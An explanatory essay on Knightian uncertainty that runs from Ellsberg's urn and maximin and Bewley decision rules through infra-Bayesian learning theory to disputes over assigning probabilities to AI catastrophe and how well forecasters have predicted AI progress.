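Some people are willing to bet but do not choose as if they had a single probability for each outcome. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the American economist Daniel Ellsberg imagined an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. He first offered people a choice between $100 if a ball drawn was red and $100 if it was black. Most preferred to bet on red. He then offered a choice between $100 if the ball was either red or yellow and $100 if it was either black or yellow. Most preferred black or yellow.

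No single probability of drawing black, *b*, fits both choices. Someone who prefers to bet on red rather than black must think *b* is less than 1/3. The bet on red or yellow wins unless the ball is black, so its chance is 1 − *b*, while the chance of black or yellow is 2/3. Someone who prefers black or yellow must therefore think 1 − *b* is less than 2/3, so *b* is greater than 1/3. Dislike of risk cannot explain the pattern, because every bet pays either $100 or nothing, and anyone who wants the money should take the better chance of getting it.

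The choices also violate the sure-thing principle. A yellow ball pays nothing on either of the first two bets and $100 on either of the second two, so the yellow balls should not affect the choice within either pair.

Ellsberg tried these questions on leading economists and statisticians, though not in a controlled experiment. Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu kept to Savage's postulates, or said they would. Jacob Marschak and Norman Dalkey broke them cheerfully. Savage broke them too, and was among those who stood by their choices after thinking about how those choices conflicted with the postulates. Ellsberg cared most about the people who stood by their choices, because Savage had offered the postulates as rules that reasonable people would want to follow.

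Hill notes that later experiments confirmed the preference for known chances, but that it has exceptions. When an urn may contain ten colours instead of two, people tend to bet on the unknown urn. In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve used ten red balls and twenty black or white ones, and found aversion to unknown chances only as a secondary phenomenon. The preference is therefore common enough to count against Savage's theory as a description of everyone, but it does not always hold.

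Ellsberg called the missing factor ambiguity. By this he meant the quality of a person's information about the chances, judged by its amount, type, reliability and consistency. He quoted Knight's remarks on confidence in support. He also pointed out that his results contradict Knight's remark that someone who does not know an urn's proportions must bet as if they were even. Ellsberg observed that if everyone did that, the difference between risk and uncertainty would have little effect on what people do.

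### Choosing by the worst case

One response to the urn is to use every probability of black that the evidence allows, rather than picking one. The evidence rules out any chance above 2/3 but gives no reason to favor any of the rest. The resulting set of probability distributions is called a credal set. The table gives the expected value in dollars of each bet as the chance of black, *b*, runs from 0 to 2/3.

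| The bet pays $100 if the ball is | Expected value | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Black | 100*b* | 0 | 66.7 |
| Red or yellow | 100(1 − *b*) | 33.3 | 100 |
| Black or yellow | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

Someone who compares the lowest expected values will choose red over black (33.3 against 0) and black or yellow over red or yellow (66.7 against 33.3). These are the choices most people make. Comparing the lowest payoffs would not lead to these choices, since every bet can pay nothing.

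Gilboa and Schmeidler turned this into a general theory in 1989. Under their rule, maximin expected utility, a person gives each action *f* the score

V(*f*) = min over all *p* in *C* of Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*f*(*s*))

and picks the action with the highest score. Here *C* is the credal set, *s* is a possible state of the world (such as a black ball), *p*(*s*) is its probability under one distribution in the set, and *u*(*f*(*s*)) is the utility of what the action yields in that state. They proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms must choose in this way, much as Savage had done for a single probability.

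Their axioms still require a complete ranking but allow a preference for hedging. In the urn example, $100 bets on black and on yellow each have a lowest possible expected value of $0. Betting $50 on each instead brings in $50 whenever the ball is not red, so the expected value is about $33.30 whatever the proportions of black and yellow. A person who dislikes unknown chances can reasonably prefer this mixture to either bet alone.

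Ellsberg's own rule was less pessimistic, and it comes closest to Knight's view of confidence. It takes a weighted average of the expected value under the person's best estimate and the lowest expected value, with more weight on the estimate the more the person trusts it. Someone who thinks black and yellow equally likely, but gives that estimate a weight of only 1/4, values the bet on black at 1/4 × 33.3 + 3/4 × 0 = 8.3, and still prefers red.

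Maximin can lead to extreme caution. Hill describes someone who knows nothing about the mixture of black and white balls in an urn and allows every probability of black from 0 to 1. That person would rather bet on black from an urn known to hold one black ball and 99 white ones than from the unknown urn. A narrower range, such as 0.4 to 0.6, avoids this, but then an observer cannot tell whether the person has better evidence or minds uncertainty less. Hill points out that this ambiguity matters in climate policy, where experts are meant to supply the facts and society the values.

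### When to leave the status quo

The American economist Truman Bewley proposed a different rule in *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986), as one way to make Knight's distinction rigorous. Under this rule, a person leaves the status quo only if the alternative is better under every probability distribution in the credal set.

Suppose a factory extension will gain $120,000 if it succeeds and lose $100,000 if it fails. Its expected value is $220,000 times the chance of success, minus $100,000. A manufacturer who puts that chance at 0.55 expects to gain $21,000, so he builds. If he can say only that the chance lies between 0.4 and 0.7, the expected value ranges from −$12,000 to $54,000. Under maximin he compares the −$12,000 with the $0 he gets from doing nothing, and declines. Under Bewley's rule he also declines, because building has a positive expected value at some probabilities in the range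 but not at others.

The two rules lead to different decisions if the manufacturer has already committed himself to building the extension and can still cancel for free. Under maximin he cancels, because 0 is still better than −12. Under Bewley's rule the extension is now the status quo, and he goes ahead because cancelling is not better under every distribution. Bewley gave up the requirement that people can rank any two actions. Without an attachment to the status quo, according to *Knightian Uncertainty and Expected Utility Theory* (2000), they could then make a series of decisions that conflict with each other.

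Bewley, in *Market Innovation and Entrepreneurship* (1989), used the rule to explain who innovates. People are reluctant to take on new risks that they cannot evaluate, and more reluctant when several people have to agree. He concluded that innovation naturally falls to individual investors who are unusually tolerant of uncertainty. The Chinese and Dutch experiments found no such tolerance among people who run businesses.

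### Reversed plans and refused information

Maximin can make people abandon their own plans. Suppose a player will receive $100 if the ball drawn from Ellsberg's urn is yellow, and can also choose either red or black as a second color that pays $100. Before the draw, if he chooses black, he wins on black or yellow, and his lowest expected value is $66.67. If he chooses red, he wins on red or yellow, and his lowest expected value is $33.33. Under maximin, he therefore plans to bet on black.

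Someone then looks at the ball and tells him that it is not yellow. He updates every distribution in his set. The chance of red is now (1/3)/(1/3 + *b*), which lies between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of black lies between 0 and 2/3. The lowest expected value is 33.3 for red and 0 for black, so he switches to red, although he already knew that his bet would matter only if the ball was not yellow. If he foresees the switch, he will prefer to bet before anyone looks at the ball, and will turn down the information even though it is free. If he had a single probability for each colour, he would never have a reason to turn down free information.

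Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argue in *The ambiguity aversion literature* that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behaviour of this kind, along with sensitivity to sunk costs, and that most economists would call it absurd. They explain the choices as a misplaced habit. In ordinary life, the person offering a bet can often rig the odds, so people learn to avoid unknown chances, and they carry the habit into experiments where nobody is cheating them. Kay's warning about the deck of cards is good advice because the person offering the bet may have rigged it.

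Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, replied that such behaviour reflects basic trade-offs that arise naturally when people do not know the chances. The player at the urn gives up information to keep to a plan he prefers. Hill adds that even if the objection is correct, these drawbacks have to be weighed against the advantage of letting the quality of the evidence influence a choice.

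The objection is stronger in business than in the urn example. A manufacturer who turned down a free market survey because it might change his mind would be hard to defend. Bewley's rule can avoid the reversal, because if the plan to bet on black counts as the status quo, the news does not make red better under every distribution. But two people with the same evidence and tastes may then act differently because they started from different positions. Using a single probability avoids both problems, but in the urn example it requires a figure for black that the evidence does not supply.

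### What the models keep of Knight and what they drop

Economists who use credal sets agree with Knight that evidence may be too thin to support a single probability, and that this can change what a sensible person does. Their approach can also allow for the differences of opinion that his theory of profit depends on. *Knightian Uncertainty and Bayesian Entrepreneurship* (Gans, 2025) finds that a formal model of Knightian uncertainty is compatible with entrepreneurs who disagree, hold stronger initial beliefs than other people and learn from evidence.

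Maximin and Bewley's rule leave out Knight's account of where measurable probabilities come from. Neither refers to groups of similar cases, so "Knightian uncertainty" in the literature on these rules describes a person's beliefs or preferences rather than the records available to an insurer.

They also start from a complete list of what might happen. In the framework Hill describes, an action assigns a known consequence to every possible state of the world. This suits a case like the postponed coronation, but not a manufacturer whose factory extension may become worthless because of an invention nobody has yet imagined. The framework also cannot accommodate the view that uncertainty begins where people cannot classify what might happen.

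The limits of a credal set are themselves exact numbers. If the lowest chance of success is 0.4, the manufacturer does not build under either rule. If it is 0.46, the worst expected value is a gain of 1.2, and he builds under both. He has no group of similar extensions from which to work out which limit is right.

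## How the term entered infra-Bayesianism and the debate on AI risk

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) applied the term to free will in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, where he asked whether a machine could ever predict a person's choices. He used "Knightian freedom" for physical unpredictability so deep that nobody could put probabilities on the outcome. A radioactive atom does not have it, because physicists know its chance of decaying in the next hour, but a brain might if its behaviour depended on microscopic details of the early universe that no one can know. Aaronson thought known physics allowed this, though he did not claim that brains work this way.

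Knight had used undetermined factors to explain why a die's chances can be measured, but Aaronson thought that some such factors might have no measurable chances. In a discussion started by the user shminux on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, a reader asked why each unknown detail couldn't be treated as a fair coin. Aaronson replied that nothing justifies assuming even odds rather than, say, one to two. With thousands of such details, a slightly wrong assumption about each would make the whole forecast almost worthless.

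In the same discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, used the term for how he felt when estimating when advanced AI would arrive. He got a different probability each time he asked himself, and he knew there were causes he had not accounted for. Knight's manufacturer has a similar doubt about his own estimate. But Yudkowsky held that a person still has to turn such a feeling into betting odds.

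### Soares against maximin

In *Knightian Uncertainty: A Rejection of the MMEU Rule*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares (2014) argued against someone he had talked to who chose by maximin. He imagined two boxes, each with drawers A and B. The player has to pick a drawer without knowing which box he faces. Drawer B pays $2 in the first box and $10 in the second. Drawer A holds a gamble with a 99% chance of losing $1,000. Suppose the gamble is the same in both boxes and wins $99,300 the other 1% of the time, so its expected value is 0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × 99,300 = $3. Someone using maximin compares the drawers' lowest expected values, $3 for A and $2 for B, and picks A despite the 99% chance of losing $1,000.

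Soares concluded that someone who follows maximin guards against one kind of uncertainty and gambles freely on the rest. He thought people should express caution through their utilities. If losing $1,000 would ruin someone, they should give that loss a very low utility, and drawer A then looks bad under any rule. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule also uses utilities, so it can rule out drawer A for the same reason, but the example shows that maximin does not supply this caution by itself.

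Soares also described a lopsided tennis match that is already over. Someone knows that one player was bound to win but not which, and so allows the probability that Anabel won to be either 0 or 1. A bookmaker offers this person odds of a billion to one on whichever player they name. Either bet loses in its worst case, so under maximin the person turns both down. Soares found this absurd. But the person could toss a coin to choose the player. The toss cannot affect a finished match, so the bet then has an even chance of winning whoever won, and under maximin the person should take it.

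Soares objected most strongly to dividing uncertainty into two kinds. He was happy for people to call their vague beliefs "Knightian" as long as they still maximised expected utility. He saw no reason for them to act as if an adversary would choose some of the outcomes they were unsure about.

### A world too complex for the learner

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel later suggested that the division arises because a learner can predict some features of the world, but others are too complex for it. They called their theory infra-Bayesianism and set it out in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), which Appel wrote under the name Diffractor.

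A Bayesian learner begins with a list of hypotheses, each of which gives a probability to everything the learner might observe. It assigns each hypothesis a starting probability, called a prior, and raises the probability of those that predict well. If the true environment is on the list, mathematicians can prove that the learner's predictions will come to match what happens. If the true environment is not on the list, which is called nonrealizability, those proofs no longer apply.

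Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, gives the example of a learner that assumes it is watching tosses of a coin with some fixed bias, all biases being equally likely. After *h* heads in *n* tosses, it puts the chance of another head at (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If heads and tails in fact alternate, this estimate settles near 1/2, which misses the pattern but does little harm. The sequence could instead run one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, doubling each time. After the four heads, the learner has seen five heads in seven tosses and puts the chance of another at 6/9, or 0.67, but the next eight tosses are all tails. At the end of every run, it gives a chance of about 2/3 to the side that is about to stop coming up, and it takes longer to correct the mistake each time.

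A programmer could add this pattern to the list. But Kosoy told Daniel Filan in an interview that no learner's list can include the real world, because the world contains the learner. A learner has to work with all its hypotheses, so each must be simpler than the learner. One reader of Gelb's essay objected that a learner can sometimes tell two hypotheses apart by choosing an easy test case, even if it can't compute either hypothesis in general. Someone replied that this was true but that such cases were contrived, since a list one could write down and learn from would still be very unlikely to contain an exact description of the universe.

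Kosoy and Appel let a hypothesis describe only part of the world. Each hypothesis is a convex set of environments, meaning the set contains every probabilistic mixture of its members. The members share the features that the hypothesis describes and can differ in everything else.

Suppose an agent watches a sequence of bits. Before each bit, it can predict the value, winning 1 if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong, or it can pass and score 0. One hypothesis is that every even-numbered bit is 0, while the odd-numbered bits may be anything. This hypothesis is represented by the set of all sequences with zeros in the even places, including sequences that no computer could generate. Once the agent has learned that the hypothesis is true, it predicts 0 for each even bit and wins 1. Any prediction of an odd bit has a worst case of −1, so it passes on those. Although it knows nothing about the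 odd bits, it can count on winning 1 for every pair of bits, or 500 over 1,000 bits.

A Bayesian could learn the even bits equally well, but would also assign a probability to each odd bit and bet whenever that probability favoured one value. Something that could predict those bets could make them all lose, cancelling the gain on the even bits.

Gelb gives a similar example with two yes-no questions, each equally likely to have the answer "yes" or "no". A predictor knows the answers and how its opponent will bet, and chooses which question to ask. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. A Bayesian who assumes that the choice of question is unrelated to his own bets expects to gain 5 cents a round on average, so he accepts. But he would be right about both questions only a quarter of the time, and otherwise the predictor asks one he will get wrong. On average he loses 0.75 × 1 −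 0.25 × 1.10, or 47.5 cents a round. An infra-Bayesian whose set includes every way the predictor might choose expects a loss in the worst case and declines, so this decision rule leads to Kay's advice about strangers with decks of cards.

### Keeping account of what did not happen

Under maximin, the player at Ellsberg's urn abandoned his plan after learning that the ball was not yellow. Kosoy and Appel wanted an update rule that would avoid this, and found that a set of probability distributions does not contain enough information to define one.

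In their example, an agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails". It does not know which of two environments, Copy or Reverse Heads, it is in, and has no probabilities for them. In Copy, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In Reverse Heads, it earns 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

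Before the toss, the best plan is to say "tails" whichever side comes up. This has an expected value of 0.5 in Copy and 0.75 in Reverse Heads, so the agent can expect at least 0.5. Naming the side that came up would earn 1 in Copy but only 0.25 in Reverse Heads.

Suppose the coin lands heads. If the agent counts only what it can still earn, each answer gets 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the answers seem equally good and the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan. To recover that reason, the agent has to add what the plan would have earned on tails, weighted by the chance of tails. This adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in Copy and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in Reverse Heads.

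| Environment | Carried over from tails | Total for saying "heads" | Total for saying "tails" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reverse Heads | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Lowest total | | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The agent says "tails", as it had planned. Each member of its set is now a probability distribution with two extra numbers, and it scores an action as

λ × (expected payoff from here on) + *b*

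where λ is the probability that this member gave to what the agent has seen (here 0.5), and *b* is the value carried over from the branches that did not happen. A final rescaling of the whole set leaves the ranking of actions unchanged.

With the same method, the player at Ellsberg's urn also sticks to his plan. If *p* is the chance of black, the amount carried over from yellow is 100(2/3 − *p*) dollars. With that amount included, a bet on black is worth $66.67 for every value of *p*, while a bet on red is only sure to be worth at least $33.33, so he stays with black.

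He does so because of a prize he can no longer win, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein criticised similar behaviour as sensitivity to sunk costs. Kosoy counts it as a strength. In Filan's interview she describes a predictor that tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100, and on tails it pays $1,000,000, but only to an agent that would have paid on heads. Before the toss, an agent that will pay expects 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 100, or $499,950, and an agent that will refuse expects $0. An agent that still counts the value of the tails outcome after seeing heads pays the $100. The argument is strong where others can foresee an agent's policy and respond to it, but a manufacturer deciding on a factory extension is seldom in that position.

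### Is worst-case reasoning paralysing?

Kosoy and Appel's agent takes the worst case within each hypothesis and then averages across hypotheses using ordinary prior probabilities. This is their answer to the objection that a worst-case reasoner seems to have no reason to do anything if the worst that can happen is that a meteor kills everyone. Suppose the agent is choosing between two slot machines that pay 0.7 and 0.4 on average. It gives 95 per cent probability to the hypothesis that the machines work normally, and 5 per cent to the hypothesis that anything could happen, including the meteor. Under the second hypothesis the worst case is 0 for both machines, so their scores are 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665 and 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38. The possibility of a meteor doesn't change which machine scores higher, because no action can prevent it.

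This works only because the agent assigned a probability to the meteor. If one hypothesis contained both the normal machines and the meteor, with no probability for either, the worst case would be the meteor whichever machine the agent chose. The agent would have no reason to prefer one machine to another, and would instead prefer anything worth doing in the last hour before the meteor struck. Infra-Bayesians therefore still need ordinary probabilities, and someone has to decide which uncertainties get them.

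The payoff the agent can count on also depends on how specific the true hypothesis is. If the only hypothesis whose set contains the real world rules out very little, the agent can be sure of almost no payoff.

### What researchers have proved and built

A 2023 review, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, found the general guarantees that researchers could then prove "pretty weak". They have since proved stronger ones for bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options and sees a result each time. In the infra-Bayesian version, each hypothesis assigns every option a convex set of possible distributions, and in every round an adversary picks one from the set. Theorists measure the learner by its regret over *T* rounds:

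regret = *T* × *V*\* − expected total reward

Here *V*\* is the highest worst-case average that someone who knew the true hypothesis could achieve. In 2024 Kosoy proved that for a large class of these problems a learner can keep its regret to roughly the square root of *T*. Ignoring constant factors, that is a total regret of 1,000 over a million rounds, or 0.001 per round. Appel and Kosoy extended the theory in 2025 to a much wider range of repeated decisions.

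Those proofs did not show that a computer could find the right choices in a reasonable time. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes a special case where it can, with regret still close to the square root of *T*. In a simpler version of the method, the learner keeps, for each option, a range of average results it considers possible. It plays the option with the best worst case, and widens the range when the results fall outside it. The paper also proves that several slight generalisations of this case are NP-hard, meaning that no fast method for them exists unless one exists for a huge family of other hard problems.

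*V*\* is a low standard because it is calculated as if the adversary always does its worst. Kosoy and Pathak point out that other researchers compare a learner with the best choice for the environment it actually faces.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working infra-Bayesian agent for simple problems of this kind. In one experiment, one of two options gave a reward 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent. In "risky" worlds, the better option also carried a chance of a catastrophic loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had no estimate of the probability that it was in a risky world. When 99 per cent of worlds were risky, it incurred the catastrophic loss in 4 per cent of runs, as did a Bayesian agent that started with the correct probability of 99 per cent.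 A Bayesian agent that started with a probability of 1 per cent incurred it in 65 per cent of runs.

When only 1 per cent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had no catastrophes, while a Bayesian with the correct prior had them in 1.5 per cent of runs. But the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, against 0.4 for the Bayesian. Its caution therefore helped only in comparison with a Bayesian whose prior was badly wrong, and considerably increased its regret when most worlds were safe. In another test, Aryal and colleagues let the first option's chance of giving a reward vary unpredictably between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second's between 0.4 and 0.8. The agent always took the second option, and would have done so however often the first had done better. Soares had already made this objection to maximin, complaining that an agent that follows it plays defensively forever.

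### Putting a probability on AI catastrophe

The article *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* counts AI among the problems where regulators may face Knightian uncertainty, and expresses doubt that maximin is the right response. It defines Knightian uncertainty as a situation in which people can imagine the outcomes but can't assign them probabilities, which is the reading of Knight that Friedman adopted. People who argue about AI risk mostly use the term this way, and disagree about whether a probability of catastrophe is meaningful.

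The AI researcher Richard Ngo took up that disagreement in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023). He observed that people worried about AI often make claims that their listeners think could never be justified by the methods used. He advised making claims that people can engage with whatever they think of Knightian uncertainty. Someone who hears that AI has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe may reject the figure without considering the reasons for it. The same person could still argue about whether developers can reliably predict what an AI system will do in a situation they have not tested.

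The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor went further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They distinguished three ways to get a probability: counting past cases, deriving it from a theory, and asking people for their judgment. These match Knight's statistical probabilities, *a priori* probabilities and estimates quite closely. There are no past human extinctions by AI to count and no accepted theory from which to calculate the chance, so only judgment is left. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments, put it at 0.38 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that governments should not base costly restrictions on figures like these.

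Those who state numbers anyway can use Ramsey's argument. A government that leaves AI alone is also betting, and without a number nobody can check whether its bet makes sense. A rough number can be enough. Suppose a safety measure would remove the whole risk. If it costs a thousandth as much as the catastrophe would, it is worth adopting whether the risk is 0.38 or 3 per cent. If it costs a hundredth as much, it is worth adopting at 3 per cent but not at 0.38, so the dispute between the two groups matters only for the more expensive measure. Under Bewley's rule, a government that accepted the whole range between the two figures would adopt only the cheaper one.

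### The forecasters' record

Knight thought people judge one another by how often they have been right. The forecasters in the 2022 tournament can be roughly judged this way, because they also made predictions about near-term AI progress. The median superforecaster expected an AI to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2035, and the median AI expert expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on several other tests of AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it by more.

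Superforecasters earned their reputation on other subjects, and their skill did not carry over to these questions, which supports part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Anyone who prefers the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent to the experts' 3 per cent because of that reputation is relying on past cases that may not resemble these questions.

The forecasters' record also favours stating numbers, because anyone can now measure the errors and see their direction. If the forecasters had said only that AI would improve quickly, they would have been right but learned nothing. Ngo's advice has a similar drawback, since a claim that people can discuss without agreeing on a probability may start a better conversation but is harder to score afterwards.

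These errors ran in the same direction, so they did not cancel out as the mistakes of Lloyd's underwriters did. Forecasts of different AI abilities all depend on how fast the technology improves. Someone who misjudges that pace will probably get most of them wrong, and averaging more such forecasts will not remove the error.

This doesn't show that the catastrophe estimates are also too low. Faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but it may also speed up work on safeguards, and neither the Olympiad nor the other tests measured harm. If forecasters made enough predictions about serious AI accidents or the failure of particular safeguards, someone could compare the superforecasters with the AI experts on questions much closer to the one that divides them.
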